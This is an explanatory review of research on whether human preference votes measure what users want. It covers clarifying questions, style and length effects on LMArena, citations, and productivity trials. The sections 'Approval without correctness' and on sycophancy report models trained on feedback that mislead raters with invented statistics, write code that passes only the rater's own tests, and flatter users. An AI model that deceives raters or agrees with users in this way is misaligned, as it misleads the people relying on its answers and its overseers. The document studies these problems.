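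An answer can be true without meeting the user's request. When Hao and colleagues asked for three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world, GPT-4o listed Magellan, while noting that he was born in Portugal. Depending on the topic and difficulty, between 30% and 64% of its flawed answers to factual questions contained no factual error, so a rater who only checked facts would have accepted them. This share was higher in every category for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so fact-checking would have caught a smaller share of its failures. That is evidence against the researchers' conclusion that fact-checking becomes less effective as models get larger.

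The Magellan answer also gives reason to doubt that the score measures only understanding. GPT-4o evidently understood the requirement but failed to meet it, since it apologised for Magellan's birthplace in advance. The researchers found such remarks often. The same is probably true of many poems, because some instructions were hard to carry out, such as one for lines of exactly seven words with each word ending in a different vowel.

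The method also misses anything the user left unsaid, because it works only from the words of the request. For "Can you improve this?", it would pass both the proofread letter and the rewrite. GPT-4o extracted the constraints and judged the answers, including its own. The scores were much closer to those of human graders than a language model's single overall rating was, with a mean squared error of 0.50 against 4.72. However, the graders were told to mark the answers constraint by constraint, which explains some of the agreement. The models date from 2024 and none of them reasoned in steps before answering, so the failure rates are out of date, but the method is still usable.

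### Clarifying questions

When a request is unclear, the best response may be a question, but how well a question scores in a preference test depends on when users vote. Suppose a model C asks each of the 100 people with cover letters whether they want proofreading or a rewrite. If they vote right after the question, the 60 who wanted proofreading will prefer model A, which has already done it, and C can win at most 40% of comparisons. If they answer and vote after C has done what they asked, C ties with A for those 60 and beats it for the other 40. C's win rate is then 70%, counting each tie as half a win.

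Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that models seldom asked clarifying questions because they were trained on the preferences of raters who judged a single turn and favored complete answers. They proposed that raters answer the model's question and see its next response before judging.

The researchers tested the idea on short factual questions for which several annotators had recorded different correct answers, for instance because "football" means different games to different people. Each recorded answer stood for a simulated user who expected it. The researchers trained models to ask questions, then trained them further using either a signal from a reward model trained on single-turn preferences or one based on whether the simulated users got the answers they expected. They measured performance with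 F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model's answers include more of the expected ones and fewer others.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with single-turn preferences added | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with later outcomes added | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

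Single-turn preferences helped one model a little and made almost no difference to the other two, while outcomes helped all three. This shows that single-turn preferences are a poor way to distinguish useful questions from useless ones. It is plausible that raters penalise questions as such, but these results don't show it because every model in the last three rows always asks a question, so the claim remained a conjecture.

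The users in this experiment also knew more than real people, who usually don't know the answer to a factual question they ask. GPT-4 played the users, and it was given the expected answer before it replied to the model's question. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the answer, but hints could still get through. Such hints might partly explain why asking also raised Llama 3's score on questions that were not ambiguous, from 31.2 to 42.9.

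*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which rating only the immediate response penalised a clarifying question. A user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One response immediately supplied code that also removed common words, which the user had not requested. Another asked about the user's preferences. A language model rating helpfulness favoured the incorrect code. When the score also covered the next few simulated turns, the question scored much higher than the code. This is a single case with no human raters, but it matches the pattern that Zhang and colleagues had predicted.

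A model that asks for clarification more often can also ask when it doesn't need to. In a test with ambiguous and unambiguous questions, GPT-4o asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous ones. The model that Wu and colleagues had trained to consider later turns asked on 53% of the ambiguous questions, but also on 28% of the unambiguous ones.

They then had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the untrained version of the same small Llama model, the trained version raised people's satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Telling the untrained model to ask questions worked less well. People took longest with that assistant, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A test that runs for a whole conversation can measure whether an assistant's questions help or irritate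 people. But these participants rated their own documents, and nobody had recorded their intentions beforehand, so the higher satisfaction need not mean that the documents matched what they wanted more closely.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. A written brief set three firm requirements for each decision, such as having the lock installed within a week. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences, for instance whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Everyone received one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them. For those who had answered questions, even the faulty answers respected the preferences they had just expressed.

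The questions increased satisfaction and perceived understanding, which is a person's impression that the model has understood the request, whether or not it has. But participants spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that one of the questions had covered. For example, someone who has just told the assistant how they want the lock installed may assume that it also got the installation date right.

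Part of the extra satisfaction was deserved, because the answers did fit these participants' preferences, but the extra trust in the faulty answers was not. In a preference test, a model that asked such questions would get credit for both. The researchers could tell the two apart only because of the planted faults, which shows the advantage of having the requirements on record.

However, the participants got their requirements from a brief, not from their own needs. People who really needed a lock by Friday would probably check the date. Only six of the 21 participants in a pilot noticed a broken requirement, so the faults were easy to miss even for people asked to evaluate the answer.

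### Personalised requests and criteria

Many people choose between models by trying them on their own work, a practice known as vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical volunteers and found that 82% had done it. The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons from blogs, videos and forums, and concluded from both sources that vibe-testers personalise what they ask and how they judge the answers.

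They automated both steps for short programming problems. A language model read a description of an imaginary user, such as a beginner or an advanced developer, and rewrote each problem as that user might put it. Other language models then judged two answers from the user's point of view, on qualities such as clarity, tone and fit with the user's way of working. If only one answer solved the problem, it won regardless of those qualities. One comparison was between GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o, and the table gives GPT-5.1's win rate.

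| Imaginary user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personalised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

If the four users were equally represented, GPT-5.1 would win 44% of comparisons on the original problems and about 88% on the personalised ones. A developer comparing the same two models on the same underlying tasks could report that users prefer the old model or that they overwhelmingly prefer the new one, depending on which version of the problems it used.

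The beginner's row resembles the cover-letter example. Nothing in the original problem indicates that a beginner wrote it, so the 9% win rate shows that GPT-5.1's default answers suit beginners badly, not that it misread a beginner's request. When the request includes what the beginner wants, GPT-5.1 apparently adapts much better than GPT-4o. This is a strength in following stated wishes, and users who don't state theirs still get the default answer.

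The size of the swing is uncertain, partly because GPT-5.1 rewrote the problems, competed in the comparison and was one of the three judges. The researchers found mostly similar results when another model did the rewriting, and a comparison between two Google models, which GPT-5.1 did not judge, also shifted strongly towards the larger model for most users. Bias from GPT-5.1 therefore can't explain the whole swing, but all the judges could still favour the kind of answer that personalised requests produce.

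Itzhak and colleagues checked the language-model judges against six graduate students, who each made 12 comparisons on behalf of a beginner or an advanced developer. On the original problems, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the models 89% of the time. On the personalised requests, these figures fell to 40% and 50%. The study included only eight personalised items, and the students found the task exhausting and sometimes skimmed the longer answers. The researchers reasonably call this part inconclusive, so human judgements have not confirmed the result in the one condition where the winner changed. The low agreement is also another sign that it is hard to judge on behalf of somebody else, even with a written description of what that person likes.

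The researchers also told the students not to judge correctness. This made sense for checking judgements of fit, because the researchers tested separately whether the code worked. But in the survey, 92% of respondents said they look for correctness in an answer, compared with 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with their work. An answer with the perfect tone and level for a beginner is no use to them if the program doesn't run, and beginners are the users least likely to notice the problem before running it.

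## Experiments on style, confidence and correctness

A rater can only reward an answer for being correct after noticing that the other one is wrong. Suppose the tenant with the broken heating asks how soon the landlord has to repair it. One model says the law allows 24 hours. Another says the deadline depends on where the tenant lives, and asks for the location. If the tenant's area has no 24-hour rule, the first answer could do harm, but a rater who doesn't know tenancy law may well prefer it because it sounds definite.

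Experiments have tested whether the form of an answer changes people's preferences when its content stays the same, and whether the answers people prefer are more often true. These are separate questions. A model can gain votes through the form of its answers without misleading anybody, so a bias towards a certain style doesn't by itself show that preferred answers are less accurate.

### Confident wording and missed errors

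In an early experiment on tone, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) gave five language models one of several hidden instructions about how to sound, such as to answer authoritatively, to be cautious and uncertain, to use technical language, or to use words a child would understand. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and another rated its quality from 1 to 5. Because the instructions might have changed the actual number of errors, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

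The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones, which suggests that confident wording made mistakes harder to spot. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written without any special instruction, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers thought they contained more. (These comparisons leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% under the cautious instruction.)

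Quality ratings followed the same pattern. They correlated with how assertive an answer sounded (0.68), and answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest ratings, though the refusals may partly explain this.

The instructions changed what the models said as well as how they said it, so the test did not isolate the effect of form. The researchers also acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. A cleaner design would take one answer, edit only the words that express confidence, and show each version to different raters.

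In a separate set of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten types of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors, and details that didn't match the text the user had supplied, lowered it much less. Different people gave the overall ratings and checked for errors, so the raters may have missed these mistakes rather than forgiven them, since factual errors are harder to spot than refusals. Even the crowdworkers checking for errors agreed much more about refusals (0.94 on a scale corrected for chance) than about factual errors (0.64).

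The researchers also slipped in some answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them too, although neither depends on the request. Apparently a bad overall impression affected their other judgements. A narrower question about how well an answer fits the user's intent is probably open to the same effect.

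All five models are now at least three years old. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to see, so the number that raters miss has probably changed and could be higher or lower.

### Length and formatting on LMArena

Chatbot Arena's votes contain too many differences in style for anyone to rewrite every answer, so its operators adjusted for style with statistics. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

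P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

The β values are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length or the number of headers, bold passages or lists), and each γ is the weight voters seem to give that feature. All the strengths and weights are fitted to the votes at once. If a model wins only as often as its long answers would predict, its adjusted strength is no higher than average.

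LMSYS calculates the difference in a feature f between answers A and B as (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), then rescales it. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but 0.02 when they are 520 and 500 tokens long. This makes sense, because a reader would barely notice 20 extra tokens in an answer of 520.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the units are standard deviations, as is usual after such rescaling, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56.2% of the time against an equally good one. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o at about the same rate, 56.8%, on creative requests. Length probably does not explain that lead, because GPT-4.5's answers were much shorter in two of OpenAI's published examples. If those examples were typical, a preference for length would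 have worked against GPT-4.5.

The adjustment rearranged the August 2024 rankings. The table shows some of the changes for all prompts and for a subset of hard ones.

| Model | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 11 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
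| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini ranked five places above the older GPT-4 Turbo before the results were adjusted for style, and two places below it afterward. Whether voters preferred the newer model therefore depends on whether style counts. The ranking at the top did not change, so style can't be the only reason for ChatGPT-4o's success.

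Formatting can matter more than length for a particular model, although LMSYS calls length the dominant factor. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. Presumably its answers differed from its rivals' more in their plainer formatting than in their shorter length.

LMSYS points out that this adjustment may attribute some of the effect of quality to length, because a step-by-step explanation is longer than a bare answer and often better. A style-adjusted ranking can therefore penalise a model for giving users the detail they asked for.

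Some evidence suggests that how much voters value length depends on what they asked. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected votes on a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. The weight for length was 0.334 across all requests, but only 0.156 when the user was looking up a fact. This is probably because people want a full answer when they ask for an analysis, but care less about length when they ask for a date. If so, part of the preference for length is a preference for answers that fit the request. A single weight for all requests, as in the LMSYS formula, would correct too much for factual questions and too little for the rest.

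LMArena has since applied the method to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added controls for the number of emojis and for sentiment, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, because recent models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive. They give the same warning, since cheerful answers could also be better. For a request like the one about a failed test, tone is a large part of what the user wants, and adjusting for it would remove its effect from the results.

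### Citations that do not support the claim

Search Arena also tests whether an answer can win votes by looking accurate without being accurate. Its users wrote their own requests, saw two unlabelled answers with links to web pages, and cast more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks. They tended to prefer the answer with more citations. Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model check each citation in about 800 conversations against the page it linked to.

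Citations that supported the claim were associated with more votes (weight 0.29), and irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some irrelevant citations were tangentially related to the claim, and in other cases the model had invented a connection. Users would have had to open the links to find out, and because the two weights are so close, few users probably did so often.

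Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also be more thorough in other ways. A tester could check whether the citations themselves win votes by adding irrelevant links to one of two identical answers.

Even experts also had trouble predicting the users' votes. Three expert annotators judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Miroyan and colleagues do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. A first-person rater's vote can thus be a good guide to what that person wanted without reliably showing whether the sources support the answer.

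Part of the preference for models that search is deserved. Miroyan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the ordinary Chatbot Arena and hid the citations, so voters couldn't have been responding to the links. Neither version had a significant lead overall, but voters preferred the one with search when they were looking up facts. They seem to have noticed that its answers contained more precise dates, names and figures, although nobody checked whether those details were right.

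Length has less influence on expert raters who have the sources in front of them than on Chatbot Arena's raters. On SciArena, researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. *SciArena* (2025) reports a weight for length of 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons, by 102 researchers, and found no significant effect of length. They also found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations made an answer 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while the same increase in the diversity of its sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win.

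Together, the two results show that the researchers disliked repetition, not that they disliked evidence. If one answer cited four papers once each and another cited the same four papers twice each, their sources would be equally diverse, but the researchers would tend to prefer the first. In a second, much smaller set of 169 comparisons, experts with doctoral training also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the list of references.

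The contrast with Search Arena fits the idea that people who can check sources are less easily impressed by them. But the experts also differed from ordinary users in other ways, including their subject and their habits as readers of papers, and Hou and colleagues didn't record whether the experts opened the sources. They also tested four language models as judges, without giving them access to the sources. The models gave diversity roughly three to four times as much weight as the experts did, and two of them strongly preferred longer answers. Replacing expert raters with a model may therefore bring back a bias that the experts didn't have.

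### Approval without correctness

Testing whether raters approve of false answers is harder than counting words or citations, because the tester needs to know the truth. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

For the reading task, raters saw two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The model had chosen one answer and argued for it, and raters had three minutes to decide which was correct. The researchers trained the model in two ways, using a reward model built either from judgements of similar arguments or from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own tests. Raters didn't know which version of a model they were judging, and they earned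 more for correct verdicts.

After RLHF on Arena votes, raters accepted 9.4 percentage points more answers as correct. The increase was 6.0 points with task-specific judgements and 14.3 points in programming. Actual correctness barely changed, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the Arena case. Raters also became less accurate at judging the answers.

| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
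|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% a rater would get by tossing a coin. Most of the extra approval comes from the increase in the second column, the share of wrong answers that raters accept. If half of a model's answers are wrong, an increase in that share from 46.7% to 70.2% adds about 12 points to the model's approval rate, with no improvement in the answers.

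According to the raters' comments, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent before RLHF, and some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and sometimes relied on invented statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the rater wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test.

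There is now serious doubt about whether ordinary RLHF causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The programming reward was also crude by design, since a program earned it by passing the two easiest tests. In a version posted on the forum LessWrong, the critics say they are not questioning the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

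Their criticism concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models. It doesn't change the finding about the raters, who were real people and accepted most of the wrong answers when a model argued for them well. The experiment is still good evidence that approval can rise while accuracy stays the same, but it is weak evidence that this happens when a developer trains a model competently. The models were also small and are now well out of date.

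The raters also had only three minutes with a passage of 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit. This is a reason to give raters more time, but the result is still relevant because voters on a public site may spend even less time on an answer.

Preference and accuracy often rise together. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks with a source text, and GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o both on SimpleQA and in OpenAI's preference test. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates in a working draft that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain in welfare, and 71% for coding.

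The correlation is likely to be strongest when one model is far more capable than the other, because the weaker model makes mistakes that anyone can see. A new model and its predecessor may be much closer in capability. If both give plausible answers to the tenant's legal question, most raters will only be able to judge them by how they sound.

### Training on a preference for agreement

Agreeing with the user can also win votes without making an answer better. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data that Anthropic had published. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training a model to satisfy those preferences sometimes made it less truthful. Sharma's team also tested whether people could be misled, but Wen and colleagues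 note that the model in that test was explicitly told to deceive, so the test doesn't show what a model does by default.

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a reward model can learn that agreement is good, and what happens when training pushes harder towards higher rewards. A simple calculation illustrates the problem. In the standard mathematical treatment of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of one kind of answer over another by

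e^(Δr/β),

where Δr is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Suppose that raters prefer an agreeing answer to an equally good disagreeing one 55% of the time. By the formula for reward models, that is a difference of 0.2 in reward. If the model starts out agreeing half of the time and β is 1, it will agree 55% of the time after training. If β is 0.1, it will agree 88% of the time.

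A bias too small to notice in a single rater's choices could therefore produce a model that nearly always agrees. The calculation assumes the two kinds of answer are otherwise equal. When raters can see that the agreeing answer is wrong, the difference in reward should shrink or change sign.

A preference test would show little of this if the people judging had the same slight bias, since the model would win only 55% of the comparisons in which it agreed and the other model didn't.

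### How people rate sycophantic advice

Some newer experiments let people talk to a sycophantic model before rating it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people each discuss a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds. Half talked to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half talked to a model that the researchers had made less sycophantic.

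People rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. A separate experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts showed the same pattern with larger effects.

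The participants rated their own conversations, and many may have wanted reassurance. If so, the sycophantic model gave them what they wanted, and their ratings accurately reflected that. But someone who asks how to handle a quarrel with a friend usually also wants to keep the friend, and a rating given right after the conversation comes too early to show whether the advice helped with that.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) repeated the comparison with a much newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They tested it without special instructions and with instructions to put accuracy above agreement (the objective version), to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions, but their scores differed greatly on a test in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. They then had 200 people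 each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the objective one, on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct after repeated pushback | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
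| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People gave the lowest ratings to the version that held to the truth best. However, they were rating answers about whether the working week should be four days long, which has no correct answer, and the accuracy figures come from a different task. The instructions also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so people may have objected to its tone. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the two. A version that disagreed warmly might have been rated higher.

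In a second task, 198 other people wrote emails, including a complaint to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. A language model graded the quality of the final emails, and the grades did not differ significantly between versions. So the objective version's franker feedback did not produce measurably better emails, at least on a task this easy.

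In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people rated a more sycophantic model as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The experiment had 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, from forecasting share prices to dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own, after a chat with the ordinary model, or after a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic.

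These three experiments are compatible. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic model was about as agreeable as the products people already use, and people preferred it to a less agreeable one. Naveed and Fain also found that people preferred the ordinary model to the objective one, but found no gain from making the model more agreeable still. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation that users like best. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 also fits the idea that a model can give too much validation.

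The effects on people's decisions are less uniform. The ordinary model in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet chatting with it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, and made their decisions more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The gain was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move the median person to about the 55th percentile. The model's information apparently helped more than its flattery hurt. Most of the 249 surveyed experts had expected the opposite.

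Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots with each other, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be true. Advice from a sycophantic model could be better than no advice and still worse than advice from a franker model. The task also matters. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a sycophantic assistant made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions about a technical problem.

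A new model that is less sycophantic than its predecessor may therefore lose votes because it gives better advice, as GPT-5 may have done against GPT-4o in Surge AI's comparison. It is harder to detect when a model gains votes by becoming a little more agreeable, because it will look like one that understands people better.

Asking raters directly about sycophancy would help to tell these cases apart. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) tested a questionnaire for measuring the trait and found that people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on it than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. People recognised uncritical agreement most easily in conversations about moral questions and less easily in personal ones. These chatbots were chosen to differ sharply, and the gap between a model and its predecessor will usually be smaller. But the question is easy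 to add to a preference test, and a developer could then check whether the new model won mainly in conversations where raters thought it had agreed with them too readily.

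## Studies of how well people perform with the model

A model is useful to someone if it helps them get a better result than they would have without it or with a different model. The result might be finished work, time saved or a sounder decision. The tenant's email is useful if it gets the landlord to repair the heating sooner, or if it works just as well but takes the tenant two minutes instead of ten. Raters in a preference test usually judge responses before any of this happens.

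Judging a single answer can't show how useful it is, because that also depends on what the user does next. People rephrase requests, fix some mistakes, miss others and throw some answers away. Two equally appealing answers may need very different amounts of checking. When they vote, even first-person raters, who know what they wanted, can only guess how much work an answer will take and whether they will miss its mistakes.

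Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes two measurements of finished work. If A and B are two ways of doing the same tasks, T is the time a person takes, and D is 1 when an independent audit would find a defect in the finished work and 0 otherwise, then

time saved: τ = 1 − E[T_A] / E[T_B]

extra defects: δ = P(D_A = 1) − P(D_B = 1).

Lijo compares work done with and without AI, but the same formulas can compare a new model with its predecessor. Suppose a report takes an hour with the predecessor and 54 minutes with the new model, while the share of reports with a defect rises from 4% to 6%. The new model saves six minutes per report but adds 0.02 defects, so it breaks even when a defect takes 6 / 0.02 = 300 minutes to fix. It is the better model only for people whose defects take less than five hours to fix. A rater may prefer the new model because it is faster, without knowing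 that it leads to more defects.

### RealHumanEval

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both how much programmers liked an AI assistant and how well they worked with it. The models it tested are long out of date, but few of the studies described so far measured both.

The study included 243 participants, of whom 80% were computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to solve as many short Python problems as possible. The study initially used three models, CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b, and GPT-3.5. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of seven conditions, which were no AI, autocomplete from one of the three models, or a chat window with the chat version of one of them. When GPT-4o came out, the researchers added a chat group for it, so that group was not part of the random assignment. Each assistant had around 25 to 35 users, and 39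 people worked without one.

The models saw a task only if the programmer described it. Mozannar and colleagues designed the study this way so that the task description would stand for the programmer's "hidden true intent". That intent was hard to put into words in some of the 17 tasks. In the data problems, for instance, programmers saw an example table and the table they had to turn it into. They had to work out the rule before they could explain it to a model. Private tests then checked whether the finished code did what the task required.

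Programmers without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The table shows how that average changed with each model and how programmers responded to the model. The times and ratings combine autocomplete and chat, except for GPT-4o.

| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 s | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
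| CodeLlama-34b | −64 s (p = 0.12) | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 s (p = 0.04) | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 s (p = 0.10) | – | – | 6.9 |

Only the time saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. People completed 3.6 tasks on average. Those with GPT-3.5 completed the most and those with CodeLlama-7b the fewest, but none of the differences between groups were significant. The researchers think the session was too short for the time saved to lead to more completed tasks. They also excluded anyone who completed no tasks, which could hide some of the harm done by a poor assistant.

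The researchers measured preference by counting how often programmers accepted autocomplete suggestions and how often they copied code from a chat reply. Programmers did not compare answers side by side, because each used only one assistant. The three models ranked in the same order on both measures as in the helpfulness ratings, with CodeLlama-34b last.

People finished tasks 22.8% faster with the chat version of CodeLlama-34b than with that of CodeLlama-7b (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%), yet they accepted and copied less from the larger model and rated it lower. The differences in acceptance and copying were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that programmers preferred the smaller model. It does show that people can work faster with a model without responding to it more favorably.

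The programmers' comments suggest why. Among those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete, 54% complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for the smaller model. It sometimes made suggestions that were unrelated to the code or in the wrong programming language. Its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. The complaints about context are partly about misunderstood intent, and they may well have been justified. But programmers can easily ignore a bad suggestion, so a model that often misunderstands their intent can still save them time when it gets something right.

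Scores on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems that models solve alone, better predicted which models people worked faster with, at least for the three original models, but they poorly predicted the size of the gain. GPT-3.5's chat version scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b's, but people were only 8.3% faster with it, with an interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster.

Accepting a suggestion is also a weak sign that it helped. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers watched recordings of their own sessions with GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete assistant, and labelled what they had been doing. Some had accepted code to read it with the editor's colour highlighting, or had planned to check it later. Counting this kind of activity nearly doubled the estimate of the time people spent dealing with suggestions. The paper also cites an experiment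 in which 24 people clearly preferred Copilot, although it did not make them significantly faster. In RealHumanEval, how often programmers kept suggestions matched their performance better than how often they accepted them, since suggestions from CodeLlama-34b stayed in their code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial on real work, run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly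 used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

For a task that would take an hour without AI, these averages mean that developers believed they had needed 48 minutes with AI when they had needed 71. Although they misjudged the effect of AI, they knew fairly well which tasks were long. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

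The trial tests people's perception of a benefit, and nobody in it compared one model with another. A developer who overestimates every AI tool by the same amount could still correctly say which of two is better. The error matters for a preference test if it is larger for one model than for the other, which could happen if, for example, the new model spares people more typing but gives them more code to check.

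One probable cause of the slowdown is that the models were missing what this report calls implicit constraints. Developers said the models lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. One described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case of backwards compatibility, and said this kind of context was "very hard to give" to the model. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggested changes, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. Developers still thought AI had saved them time.

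However, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that they got some value from it, and some developers said that working with AI took less effort. It is reasonable to prefer a slower tool that makes work less tiring, so the developers' preference for AI may have been sound even though they were wrong about speed.

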